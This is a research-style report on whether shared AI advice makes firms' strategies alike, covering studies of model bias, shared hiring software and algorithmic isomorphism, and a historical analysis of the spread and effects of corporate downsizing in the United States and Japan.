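| 0.1 | 70 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 33 | 2 |
| 1 (one model) | 70 | 46 | 1 |

A correlation of only 0.1 more than triples the standard deviation. The industry's success then varies as much as it would with nine firms deciding independently.

When all the firms choose the worse strategy, nobody has results from the better one to compare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, considers several objections to using one algorithm for all decisions of a kind, and finds the loss of information more compelling than the worry that some people will be rejected everywhere.

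The better strategy may also differ between firms. Suppose strategy A suits 70 of 100 firms and strategy B suits the other 30. If every firm follows a model that always recommends A, 70 firms choose well. If the firms instead judge independently and are right 70% of the time, about 70 still choose well, but about 42 choose B. Average performance would be about the same in both cases, so a researcher who measured only performance would miss the loss of variety.

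### A test of fashionable advice

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina tested in 2026 whether language models favour fashionable strategies, and called the result "trendslop". Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that they ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The prompts asked the models to choose between two options, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to automate jobs or to augment the people who do them. The models usually favoured the same option, and often kept a strong preference even when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons. Rogelberg gives no percentages, so the strength of the bias is hard to judge.

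Accounts differ on whether giving a model more context makes its advice less uniform. IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* describes near-identical recommendations regardless of industry, context or level of detail. But in a replication, *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, specific information about the organisation made GPT-4o reverse its advice. The model also gave a direct recommendation in 98% of its answers, up from 72%. The replication had only 240 runs, split between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both models are now old, but it still casts doubt on the claim that context makes no difference.

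Agreement between models also doesn't prove that their advice is bad. If a prompt contains little information about a firm, a good human adviser might recommend long-term growth every time too. The scenarios were simulated, so there were no business results to show which option was better.

The models were biased towards augmenting workers over automating their jobs, so executives who followed the models' advice would be more likely to buy tools for their staff than to cut jobs.

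Other research has found that AI models are biased towards whatever is already in place. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports on a study that sent 11 models nearly 55,000 prompts, many about choices that affect the climate. When the prompts asked whether to go ahead with a policy or plan, the answer was yes 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% if it was new. If the models have the same bias about management practices, their advice would make firms slower to adopt a new practice and, later, slower to abandon it.

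Managers can also bring ordinary imitation into AI advice through their prompts. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that ChatGPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what people had done even when that behaviour clearly revealed nothing about their preferences. A manager who mentions that three competitors have bought a screening tool may therefore get a recommendation to buy it and mistake this for independent advice.

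### Conformity from inside the firm

The three pressures that DiMaggio and Powell described all come from outside a firm, and managers respond to them knowingly. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, Endacott and Leonardi argue that AI can also make firms alike from the inside, once it makes decisions for them. Their reason is that such software learns from the combined data of all its users, because one user's data is too sparse (aggregation), and picks the action most likely to produce an outcome that its developers have chosen (optimisation). The firm ends up with practices that suit the average user, possibly without anyone there deciding to change anything.

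Their example is an AI agent that schedules meetings. They interviewed five of its developers and 15 users, 13 of them twice. The developers had optimised the agent to arrange as many meetings as possible, and a large share of its users were salespeople. People in other jobs found that their calendars began to look like a salesperson's. One man at a start-up, who used to do a lot of creative work alone, now had more meetings with strangers.

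The example makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't test it. The researchers relied on what users noticed and had no comparison group, so they can't rule out that people who adopt a scheduling agent were about to hold more meetings anyway. Endacott and Leonardi concede that they may be describing only the spread of a practice, without the social expectations that DiMaggio and Powell described. Some users noticed the change and began to think about how they wanted to work, which could lead them to overrule the software.

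Endacott and Leonardi call the process algorithmic isomorphism in the published version of their paper, *Artificial intelligence as a mechanism of algorithmic isomorphism* (2024). Galang, Nylund and colleagues use the term more broadly in *Algorithmic isomorphism* (2025), for a process in which deep learning algorithms rather than people determine the form organisations take. They expect firms to organise themselves around data and behave increasingly alike.

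This argument is entirely theoretical, and part of it could weaken the conclusion. Galang and colleagues also expect data to become the main source of competitive advantage. Firms with different data should then get different recommendations, unless they all rely on a vendor's pooled data, as the users of the scheduling agent did.

### Employers that share a hiring vendor

The best field evidence on shared software comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used software from the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and the software then either recommends them or doesn't. On average it did not recommend 42% of applications, and employers typically reject those.

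Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, the figure would have been roughly 3% (0.42⁴). Among those who applied for ten, 4% got no recommendation, compared with almost nobody if the decisions had been independent. Some employers shared the same model, but few people applied to two employers that did. Most of the similarity in decisions came from different models that used the same game results, which pymetrics stored for 330 days.

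For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Shared rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. But the earlier researchers had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every company to turn down. Real applicants differ, and separate human recruiters might also have rejected many of the same people pymetrics didn't recommend. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the similarity the shared vendor caused.

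Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with language models and real résumés. When 20 firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen interviewees at random. Firms were least successful at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same model, and most successful when they used the latest models from different companies. The latest models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy made up for this.

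Theoretical results differ on how much shared algorithms reduce overall welfare. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2021 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which welfare can fall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better than every alternative. But *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which models a hiring market with shared advice, finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

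### How AI could make firms more different

AI could also give firms less reason to copy each other. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. A retailer that could never afford a consultant can now have a model work out from its staff records which recruits stayed. If AI makes this kind of analysis cheap enough, more firms will check for themselves whether a practice works instead of joining a cascade.

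Whether firms that take AI advice become alike probably depends on which decisions they leave to the model. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 entries to coding contests between 2019 and 2026. Programmers often set a "random seed", an arbitrary number that makes results repeatable. By May 2026, 92% of the entries that set one used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. That share began rising much faster after ChatGPT appeared. Variable names and routine code also became more alike, but the contestants' approaches to the problems stayed as varied as before. Burtch attributes this to people telling the AI which approach to use and leaving the details to it.

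Firms may have less reason to be original than entrants in the contests, which reward original solutions. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people rewarded for originality used less of the AI's text and, in one study, spent up to 50% more time writing prompts. Participants with more experience of AI followed its suggestions more closely, so managers' choices could converge further as they get used to consulting it.

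Managers who consult AI early may also let it shape more of their thinking than they realise. In *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, students came up with more alternatives when they had AI help. When they also used AI to define the problem, their alternatives became less strategic. The researchers suggest that the AI's description of the problem limited what students looked for afterwards.

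Firms that share a source of ideas stay more varied if each one checks which ideas suit it. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) found in a simulation that firms choosing from a common list of practices after judging the local fit lost less than half as much variety as firms that copied their best neighbour. The simulation doesn't test AI, and the two groups differed in more than one respect. But it suggests that an AI model would reduce variety less if it offered managers five options to test instead of a single answer.

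Making the same choices as others is sometimes an improvement. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied American savers whose investment platform introduced an AI assistant. Those who used it moved 7.6 percentage points more of their investment from individual stocks to index funds, which reduced the return they lost through poor diversification by an average of 0.43 percentage points. Index funds suit most savers, but a firm's strategy may become unprofitable once every competitor follows it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* reports experiments in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded being different, while people's choices diverged.

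### Data that could decide between the two

No study has yet linked the AI advice firms got to the strategies they then chose. Baldinger's method would work for this, because she linked investors' questions and the AI's answers to the investors' later trades. A similar study of firms would link their prompts and the AI's answers to later decisions, such as which hiring tool they bought, and compare firms that got access to AI at different times.

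After a firm starts using AI, its own circumstances should predict its choices better if AI tailors advice, and less well if AI makes firms alike. In the second case, practices should also vary less across the industry. Both effects could occur in the same firm, for different decisions. Larger firms and those that depend more on assets such as software and brands adopted ChatGPT first, and *How Organizations Use AI* warns that this could widen productivity differences between firms. A study would therefore have to measure differences in practices separately from differences in performance.

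Model updates offer a better test of whether firms are following AI advice or imitating each other. When a developer releases a new version that recommends a different strategy, firms that rely on it should change strategy at about the same time, while similar firms that use another model should not. Imitation couldn't easily explain this difference, because neither group would need to know what the other was doing.

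## How downsizing spread in the United States and Japan

Researchers have tracked downsizing from firm to firm over many years, which they can't yet do for an AI practice. Downsizing is an intended reduction of a firm's personnel, usually meant to raise efficiency. It became common among large American companies in the 1980s and early 1990s, and among Japanese ones a few years later. In both countries, researchers have tested whether firms imitated each other or cut jobs for their own reasons.

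### From a sign of decline to a mark of good management

For decades after the Second World War, until the mid-1980s, American managers believed that "bigger is better," according to Whetten and Cameron's *Organizational-Level Productivity Initiatives*. *Fortune* magazine ranked companies by size rather than profit, and firms rewarded successful managers with more staff. Companies cut jobs when sales fell or when they were close to failing, and they nearly always cut factory jobs. In the early 1980s, nine out of ten companies that cut blue-collar jobs kept all their white-collar ones.

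By the early 1990s, managers were presenting job cuts as a way to raise productivity, and were cutting office staff too. McKinley, Sanchez and Schick (1995), in *Organizational downsizing*, quote a management book that called planned downsizers "heroes" and a *Fortune* article that said chief executives had "wee-ness envy". *Some Ideological Foundations of Organizational Downsizing* (1998) traced two ideas through the business press of the time, both of which made job cuts easier to defend: employees should rely on themselves rather than on an employer, and firms should get rid of bureaucracy.

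More than 85% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, cut white-collar staff between 1987 and 1991, according to a figure that McKinley and colleagues cite. The total could be that high even if only a minority of firms cut jobs in any one year. Whetten and Cameron report that between a third and a half of medium-sized and large firms downsized in each year from 1988. If a random third of firms cut jobs every year, 87% would do so at least once in five years (1 − (2/3)⁵). It is harder to explain why so many firms cut office jobs in any one year, when few had done so a decade earlier.

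Layoffs did not become more frequent. In *The Changing Relationship Between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices*, Farber and Hallock (2008) counted 4,273 announcements of job cuts in the *Wall Street Journal* by companies that had been in the Fortune 500 at some point, with 1,529 in the 1970s, 1,533 in the 1980s and 1,211 in the 1990s. The number rose and fell with unemployment, with 320 in 1982 and 48 in 1997. But the cuts increasingly included salaried workers. Among announcements that gave the type of staff, the share that included them rose from 52% in the 1970s to 82% in the 1990s. The reasons that firms gave also changed. An account of the wave therefore mainly has to explain why firms began making a different kind of job cut.

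### Constraining, cloning and learning

McKinley and colleagues asked why companies were so eager to downsize when surveys already suggested that many of them missed their targets. They answered with DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures, which they renamed constraining (coercive), cloning (mimetic) and learning (normative). "Learning" here means what managers pick up from business schools and careers, not finding out from other firms' results whether a practice works.

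Constraining was pressure from people whose approval companies needed, above all investors and the analysts who advised them. Once they expected large firms to be lean, a firm that hadn't made cuts had to explain why. The columnist Russell Baker joked in 1993 that a boss who hadn't fired enough people to fill an army division would have trouble at "the CEO Club".

Learning could spread downsizing through the cost accounting that business schools taught. Suppose a factory makes ten parts and has $1 million a year in shared overheads, which its accountants divide equally, so each part carries $100,000. The factory finds that it can buy two of the parts more cheaply from a supplier, and it lays off the workers who made them. The building and the managers still cost $1 million, so each of the remaining eight parts now carries $125,000. Two more parts then look too expensive to make. If the factory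 buys those as well, the other six carry about $167,000 each. By following this method, the factory keeps shrinking its workforce even though it makes its parts as well as it did before.

Managers also learned from each other's careers that cutting jobs could be rewarded. McKinley and colleagues describe Jack Grundhofer, known as "The Ripper", who learned to cut jobs at the bank Wells Fargo and went on to run another bank. In a better-known case soon afterwards, Al Dunlap cut 11,000 jobs at Scott Paper. *Business Week* reported in 1996 that he had won "widespread plaudits", and according to Y Magazine's *Downsizing or Dumbsizing*, he received $100 million for a little more than two years' work.

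The main example of cloning is the oil industry. In 1994 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Texaco was cutting staff in response to similar moves by Mobil and British Petroleum. Atlantic Richfield, Unocal, Royal Dutch/Shell, Elf Aquitaine, Exxon, Chevron and Amoco were also shrinking at the time. McKinley and colleagues interpret this as firms copying one another, as well as admired companies in other industries, such as General Electric and Xerox.

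The example is weaker evidence of cloning than it looks. All ten companies sold much the same products at world prices, so a fall in those prices would have given all of them a reason to cut costs at once. Texaco may also have been responding to competition rather than imitating its competitors, since a company will lose money if its rivals have lower costs and it does nothing. The rest of the evidence for cloning is indirect. McKinley and colleagues cite studies in which companies imitated each other's acquisitions and savings banks followed large, successful competitors into new markets. They reasonably infer that firms could copy job cuts too, but they don't test this explanation.

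### Where the pressures should be strongest

The account does make predictions, because McKinley and colleagues name four conditions that strengthen the three forces.

| Condition | Example | Forces it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on others for resources | A company with much of its stock in the hands of large investors | Constraining |
| Ambiguous performance standards | A corporate headquarters or research laboratory | Constraining and cloning |
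| Uncertain core technologies | A consulting firm, advertising agency or film studio | Constraining and cloning |
| Frequent interaction between firms | Companies that hire each other's executives and use the same consultants | All three |

The two middle conditions concern how well managers can tell what they need. A brewer knows roughly how many people it takes to make a given amount of beer, and has a clear reason to shrink a plant that runs at 60% of capacity. Nobody knows how many people an advertising agency needs to produce a good campaign, so its managers are more likely to look at what other agencies do. McKinley and colleagues think this is why middle managers and office staff suffered so much in the 1990s. Their output is hard to measure, so it is hard to show that a firm has too few of them.

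Firms may have cut office staff simply because they had too many. In American manufacturing, the share of employees who didn't work directly in production rose from 19% in 1950 to 32% by the mid-1980s, and Whetten and Cameron note that American carmakers had more than twice as many levels of hierarchy as Japanese ones.

The oil companies also only partly fit the four conditions. They depended on investors and watched each other closely, but refining oil is about as predictable as chemical processing, which McKinley and colleagues give as an example of a technology with little uncertainty.

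Whetten and Cameron argue that managers of poorly performing firms are especially prone to social contagion. When a firm's revenue falls, it also loses the confidence of lenders, customers and staff, so its managers prefer a remedy that already has a good reputation. They are also short of time, and they hire consultants who specialise in the problem and can list other companies that have bought the same programme. If Whetten and Cameron are right, poor results determine which firms act, and imitation leads those firms to cut jobs instead of, say, redesigning their products. Finding that job cuts follow bad years therefore doesn't rule out imitation.

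In *A Sociocognitive Interpretation of Organizational Downsizing* (2000), McKinley and two co-authors took the argument further by comparing economic and institutional explanations with a third, that downsizing had become an institution because managers had come to share the belief that it is effective. A manager who holds this belief cuts jobs because she expects costs to fall and profits to rise, as an economist would assume, and not to impress anyone. But she got that expectation from other managers and the press rather than from results. She would give the same reasons as a manager who had calculated the effects, so researchers can't distinguish the two by asking executives why they downsized.

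### How investors reacted

If investors rewarded job cuts, chief executives had a good reason to make them, whatever the effect on the business. Executives at the time read that investors did reward them, under headlines such as "How Layoffs Pay Off". McKinley and colleagues cite a study of 194 layoff announcements by large corporations between 1979 and 1987, in which share prices rose after firms announced layoffs that they attributed to restructuring or consolidation.

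That result covers only some of the 194 announcements. Farber and Hallock list the average reaction to all of them as a fall of 0.4%. The nine other studies in their list also found falls on average.

Farber and Hallock used the standard method to measure share-price reactions to their 4,273 announcements. They estimated how each company's share price normally moved with the market, then added up the unexplained part of its movement over three days, from the day before the announcement to the day after. The average reaction was −0.59% in the 1970s, −0.24% in the 1980s and −0.06% in the 1990s. A company worth $10 billion would have lost $59 million in the 1970s and $6 million in the 1990s. For announcements with no other company news close in time, the averages were more negative (−0.91%, −0.61% and −0.23%) but also moved toward zero.

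A change in the reasons companies gave for cutting jobs accounts for little of the difference between the two decades. In the 1970s they mostly said they couldn't sell their products, which is bad news for shareholders, while in the 1990s they more often said they wanted to become more efficient.

| Reason given for the cuts | Share of announcements, 1970s | Share, 1990s | Average reaction, 1970s | Average reaction, 1990s |
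|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump in demand | 47% | 31% | −0.86% | −0.41% |
| Reorganisation | 9% | 24% | −0.11% | +0.20% |
| Costs | 14% | 22% | −0.87% | +0.29% |
| Plant closing | 8% | 8% | −0.04% | −1.50% |
| All, including other and unknown reasons | 100% | 100% | −0.59% | −0.06% |

Nearly all of the change in the average reaction came from investors reacting differently to the same reasons for job cuts. If they had reacted to each reason in the 1990s as they had in the 1970s, the new mix of reasons would have moved the average only from −0.59% to about −0.52%. In the 1970s, a company that cut jobs to save money lost about as much value as one that cut them because it couldn't sell its products. In the 1990s, the shares of a company that cut jobs to save money rose slightly. Individual reactions varied at least as widely in the 1990s as before, so investors hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

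This is some of the best evidence that job cuts became more accepted, though investors may also have reacted better because cuts were better planned. It doesn't support the idea that the stock market rewarded companies for laying people off. Even in the 1990s the average reaction was about zero, and individual reactions typically differed from the average by around five percentage points, so an executive who announced a reorganisation could not count on a gain of 0.2%. Investors had stopped punishing job cuts, which is a weaker incentive than a reward. Executives who believed the headlines may still have acted on them. A three-day window also can't capture slower pressure, such as the fear that a low share price will attract a hostile takeover.

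### Tests on American firms

The sociologist Art Budros studied downsizing programmes at Fortune 100 firms between 1979 and 1994. Rust (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Conditions and Managerial Ideologies on Corporate Downsizing*, summarises his results for publicly traded companies. The more firms had already downsized, the faster others followed, which Budros called an adoption effect. He attributed it to people coming to see downsizing as "business-as-usual" rather than a "socially dubious act". Deregulation, takeover attempts and large size also made firms more likely to downsize, while a large market share and high profits per employee made them less likely.

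So economic conditions mattered alongside imitation. But the result for profits per employee is hard to interpret because, as Rust points out, changing the number of employees affects both that figure and the measure of downsizing.

Budros also found that firms were more likely to adopt downsizing programmes at economic peaks. This seems to contradict Farber and Hallock, who found that layoff announcements were most frequent when unemployment was high, but the two studies probably counted different things. Farber and Hallock included every layoff they could find, more than a quarter of them temporary, while Budros looked at the adoption of programmes. Ordinary layoffs would then have followed the business cycle as they always had, while firms also downsized deliberately in good years, when falling sales can't explain it.

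An adoption effect alone is weak evidence of imitation, because a shared cause can also produce one. If office computers became cheaper every year, more and more firms would cut clerical jobs, and past adoption would predict new adoption even if no firm imitated another.

A second study, Budros's *The Mean and Lean Firm and Downsizing* (2002), looked for a more specific pattern in the Fortune 100 from 1979 to 1995. If downsizing became an institution, economic pressures should have mattered less over time and social pressures more, and the data supported this. Tolbert and Zucker found the same pattern in the spread of civil service rules among American cities. Both findings have the same weakness, since falling costs can produce this pattern without any copying. Budros also separated involuntary cuts from voluntary ones. Firms made involuntary cuts when they were under economic pressure and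 when people around them had come to see such cuts as natural. They chose voluntary cuts when they were shielded from economic pressure and when voluntary cuts were socially preferred.

*Changing Technical and Institutional Influences on Adoption of an Administrative Practice* (2000) covers large American firms from 1977 to 1995. It found that firms with worse results had more to gain from downsizing, but that a firm's slack, meaning its spare resources, didn't predict whether it would downsize. Slack might have two effects that cancel out. It gives firms more to cut, so on the simplest economic account those with the most slack should downsize the most, but it also makes cutting less urgent.

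Rust directly tested whether managers' beliefs helped explain downsizing. She studied 155 investor-owned American electric utilities between 1992 and 1995, when the industry expected deregulation. She scored how strongly top managers professed certain beliefs in the shareholder letters in their annual reports, then checked which companies later cut staff. Falling profit margins explained some of the cuts, but companies whose executives professed a strong belief in the benefits of market competition were also more likely to cut jobs.

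The letters came before the cuts, so executives weren't just making up a justification afterwards. But they may have been preparing one, and a utility that expected competition soon had a reason both to praise competition in its letter and to cut costs. Rust also found that companies with employee share schemes were less likely to downsize. McKinley and colleagues had recommended employee ownership as a way to depend less on outside investors, citing United Airlines, which announced new hiring soon after its employees bought 55% of its parent company. But employees who own shares also want to keep their jobs, so this doesn't show that outside investors caused the cuts elsewhere.

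*Managerial Ideologies as Rationalizers* argues that managers' ideologies affect how strongly a fall in profits leads to downsizing. If so, two companies with the same fall in profits would respond differently, depending on what their managers think a good company does in a bad year.

### Safety in numbers in Japan

Large Japanese companies hired men straight from school or college and were expected to employ them until their mid-fifties. This promise of permanent employment was itself a management practice that had spread. Employers introduced it in the 1920s to keep scarce workers, extended it after 1945 to calm militant unions, and came to present it as part of Japanese tradition. A Japanese government official used the term "bad company" for a firm that downsized, whereas the American business press admired such firms in 1993.

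Ahmadjian and Robinson (2001), in *Downsizing and the Deinstitutionalization of Permanent Employment in Japan*, followed 1,638 listed Japanese companies from 1990 to 1997, after Japan's stock market and property boom collapsed. They counted a company as downsizing if its workforce fell by at least 5% in a year, whether through layoffs, early retirement, transfers to affiliated firms or a halt to hiring. Because they used actual headcounts, they didn't count cuts that companies announced but never made. The share of companies that downsized fell from 5.9% in 1990 to 3.8% in 1991, then rose to 24.0% in 1996 and was 22.2% in 1997. By then, more than half of the companies had downsized at least once.

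Economic pressure set off the cuts. Companies with low profits, weak sales growth or repeated losses were more likely to downsize. At the same level of performance, companies were slower to cut if they were large or old, paid high wages, or had been ranked by graduates among the most attractive employers. Companies with more foreign shareholders were quicker.

These differences shrank as downsizing spread. Ahmadjian and Robinson call this "safety in numbers", because a company that cuts jobs along with hundreds of others attracts very little of the criticism it would face if it cut them alone. For example, in 1993 the electronics company Pioneer told 35 senior employees to choose between retirement and dismissal. The press treated the news as the end of permanent employment, and Pioneer backed down within weeks. A few years later, similar announcements passed without comment.

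The estimates suggest that, for a company with an average record of losses, the restraint that came with size, age, wages and reputation disappeared once an average of 14% to 19% of companies had downsized each year over the previous three years. Japan reached that level around 1996. These thresholds are approximate because each depends on several uncertain estimates.

The Japanese companies already had a reason to cut jobs and were waiting until it was safe. Each company's cuts reduced the bad publicity that the next would face, so this was a form of strategic complementarity. McKinley and colleagues described a different kind of copying, in which companies cut jobs to look modern. If the Japanese companies had been doing that, profitable ones should have joined in, and the link between poor results and job cuts should have weakened. Ahmadjian and Robinson found that the link stayed as strong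 as before.

Visibility had opposite effects in the two countries. Large firms in the United States were more likely to downsize than small ones, which Budros attributed to pressure from watching shareholders. In Japan, large firms were less likely to downsize than small ones because the press and the public were watching them. A forecaster can't tell whether being easy to see will speed up a practice's spread without knowing what onlookers think of the practice.

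In any given year, the share of other firms that had recently downsized was practically the same for every company in the Japanese study. The study therefore has 1,638 companies but only about eight different values of its most important variable, and adding more companies wouldn't fix this. Anything else that changed over those years and affected large, old companies more than others could produce the same pattern. Ahmadjian and Robinson addressed the most obvious alternatives by allowing for a steady trend over time and for economic growth, and by checking that large companies weren't just living off their reserves until their losses grew. They concede that they can't exclude every other cause. For cuts of 10% or more, most of the evidence for safety in numbers also loses statistical significance. Such cuts may have been rare enough to attract attention even in 1997, or there may have been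 too few of them to study.

Once a company had downsized, it was more likely to do so again. Whetten and Cameron mention an American company that went through 18 downsizing programmes in four decades. Counts of yearly cuts therefore include both new adopters and companies that had downsized before, so a rising count doesn't always mean that the practice is reaching new firms.

### Shareholders, foreign rivals and computers

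Shareholder pressure is the explanation closest to imitation. From the early 1980s, pension funds and other institutions became influential owners of American companies, and many wanted lower costs. Budros's finding on takeover attempts fits this explanation. So does the Japanese finding on foreign ownership, since almost all the foreign shareholders were large American, European or Australian institutions and corporations. A firm that cuts jobs because its owners insist isn't copying its peers, but the pressure can still make firms alike if investors recommend the same measures to all of them. McKinley and colleagues count it as constraining for that reason.

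Foreign competition is a cause that depends less on imitation. American carmakers' costs were more than $1,000 per car higher than their Japanese rivals', according to Whetten and Cameron. That gap is enough to explain why they cut staff, even without imitation. In *Downsizing in America*, the economists Baumol, Blinder and Wolff tested such causes across the economy. According to Marginal Revolution's summary of the book, *Facts about downsizing* (2004), they found that downsizing was more common in sectors with more foreign competition. They also found it more common in unionised industries, and concluded that firms there wanted to get rid of expensive union labour.

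Technology is another possible cause of downsizing. In 1958, the management scholars Leavitt and Whisler predicted that computers would take over middle managers' routine decisions and greatly reduce their number. Baumol and colleagues concluded that rapid technological change was the most important trigger of long-term downsizing. In their account, companies instead dismissed their least skilled workers and later hired people who could work with the new technology. In some sectors, the technology also reduced the size at which a firm was most efficient.

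That process would produce many layoffs without making firms much smaller, which is what Baumol and colleagues found. Nearly half of the large firms that announced major layoffs went on to increase their workforce by more than 10% within two or three years. Shrinking firms predominated only in manufacturing, which had less than a fifth of the country's workers and had been downsizing since 1967. Even there, smaller firms were generally growing. Retailing and services had been adding staff for years. Baumol and colleagues found "no support" for the idea that the typical American firm was going through a long and widespread reduction in size.

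The rehiring is consistent with three explanations of the layoffs. Firms may have cut jobs when sales fell and hired again when sales recovered. They may have wanted different skills and replaced the people they had dismissed. Or they may have cut jobs to look lean, then found that they still needed someone to do the work. Only the last explanation involves imitation, and headcounts alone can't distinguish it from the others, so the rehiring doesn't prove that the layoffs were a fad. Manufacturing is easier to interpret. Most of the lasting reductions happened there, and by McKinley and colleagues' criteria it should have been among the sectors least open to imitation, because its technology is comparatively certain and it faced the most foreign competition.

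### How much of the wave was imitation

In Japan, the share of companies downsizing each year rose from about 5% in the early 1990s to 22% in 1997. In Ahmadjian and Robinson's estimates, the spread of cuts among other firms accounts for a little under half of that rise, though this figure is rough. The true share could be lower, because the model may have counted the effects of other changes in those years as the influence of other firms. It could also be higher, because the model's steady time trend may have captured some of that influence. The estimate measures how much sooner firms cut because others had, not how many cut unnecessarily.

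No comparable number exists for the United States, but imitation probably explains only a minority of the jobs that American firms cut. Layoffs rose and fell with unemployment, as they had before downsizing became fashionable, and the lasting reductions were concentrated where foreign competition and new technology gave firms other reasons to cut jobs.

Imitation explains more of what was new in the wave. Falling sales can't explain why firms adopted programmes at economic peaks, nor can a change in firms' mix of reasons for downsizing explain why investors came to see it differently. Budros's finding that social influences grew stronger while economic ones weakened also supports imitation, although a steady fall in the cost of computers could have produced part of that pattern. Economic pressure probably made many firms look for savings, while other firms' example and growing approval from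 observers made job cuts the usual way to find them. Those social influences probably also spread the practice to some firms that were under little pressure.

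## What downsizing did to firms and workers

Many managers who cut jobs in the 1980s were soon disappointed with the results. In 1991 the *Wall Street Journal* published a survey by the consulting firm Wyatt in which 71% of downsized firms had cut jobs to raise productivity, but only 22% of those thought they had succeeded. Whetten and Cameron report these figures and a 1990 survey of 909 downsized American firms, in which 74% of senior managers thought that morale, trust and productivity had suffered. According to McKinley and colleagues, fewer than half of the firms in the Wyatt survey that restructured to reduce costs met their targets. They also cite an American Management Association survey in which 34% of firms had raised productivity to their satisfaction.

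These surveys are decent evidence that job cuts disappointed the people who ordered them, but poor evidence of how the cuts affected output. Managers answered from memory, and each judged success by the firm's own target. A firm that hoped for a 20% gain in productivity and got 10% could truthfully report failure. None of the surveys compared these firms with similar ones that had kept their staff. Right Associates, which ran the survey of 909 firms, earned its money by helping dismissed employees find new work, and its services are easier to sell if careless cuts look harmful. But managers have good reason to defend cuts they ordered, so their admissions of failure are somewhat credible.

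McKinley and colleagues also describe a study that used company accounts to examine 210 layoff announcements. On average, profits relative to sales, assets and equity rose in the first year after the announcement but not in the second. They never returned to their pre-layoff peaks.

Both findings are weaker than they look. Firms tend to lay people off after an unusually bad year, so profits would probably have recovered somewhat even without layoffs. The best of several past years is also an unfair standard, because it was probably a lucky year, and even a firm that had fully regained its normal profitability would fall short of it.

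### Profits and productivity

A better test compares downsizing firms with others in their industry, because a recovery in demand helps both. *Financial consequences of employment-change decisions in major US corporations* (Cascio, Young and Morris, 1997) made this comparison for 5,479 employment changes at S&P 500 companies between 1980 and 1994. Firms that only cut jobs did not have significantly higher returns on assets or shareholder returns than their industry average. Firms that also restructured their assets did better than their industry on both measures.

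Arithmetic may explain part of the second result. If a company earns $80 million on assets of $1 billion, its return on assets is 8%. If it then sells a plant worth $200 million that earned $6 million, the return rises to 9.25% ($74 million on $800 million), although the rest of the business hasn't changed. That wouldn't explain the higher share returns. Firms that sold plants as well as cutting staff may have had a clearer idea of which work they wanted to stop doing.

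Cascio's *Responsible Restructuring* extended the data to 2000 and again found no advantage for downsizers up to two years after the cuts. *Employment Downsizing and its Alternatives* (Cascio, 2009) adds that studies have followed firms for as long as nine years without finding downsizers ahead as a group. But firms that cut jobs are often in trouble, and cuts have helped a firm a great deal if it earns its industry's average return when it would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

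The broadest summary of the evidence is *Short-term pain for long-term gain?* (2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 905 correlations from 114 articles. It left out managers' own judgements of performance because those judgements rely on hindsight. Some studies compared firms that downsized with other firms, and others compared them with their own earlier results. In the table, a negative number means downsizing was associated with lower profitability in the company accounts.

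| Comparison | Time of measurement | Correlation | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downsizers and other firms | Two or more years before the cuts | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.02 |
| Downsizers and other firms | One to two years after | −0.10 | −0.18 to −0.03 |
| Downsizers and other firms | Two or more years after | −0.07 | −0.14 to 0.01 |
| Downsizers and their own earlier results | One to two years after | −0.02 | −0.11 to 0.07 |
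| Downsizers and their own earlier results | Two or more years after | −0.12 | −0.19 to −0.04 |

These correlations are small. If half the firms in a sample downsized, a correlation of −0.10 would put their average profitability about a fifth of a standard deviation below that of the others. The correlations also don't isolate the effect of the cuts, because downsizers were already behind other firms two years or more before they cut jobs. The gap was, if anything, smaller afterwards, but that doesn't show that the cuts helped, because the estimates come from different sets of studies and their ranges overlap.

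The most unfavourable result is the long-run fall in downsizers' own profitability, but the studies behind it have no comparison group. Firms in a declining industry would show the same fall whether or not they cut jobs. The meta-analysis is more useful as evidence against the claim that downsizing typically brings large and lasting gains, because such gains should have appeared somewhere in the table.

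Studies that allow for earlier performance also report mostly unfavourable results. *Dumb and dumber* found that profitability fell after American manufacturers downsized, and fell further in research-intensive industries. Goesaert, Heinz and Vanormelingen (2015), in *Downsizing and firm performance*, found that large German firms became less productive and less profitable during downsizing, and afterwards at best returned to their earlier levels.

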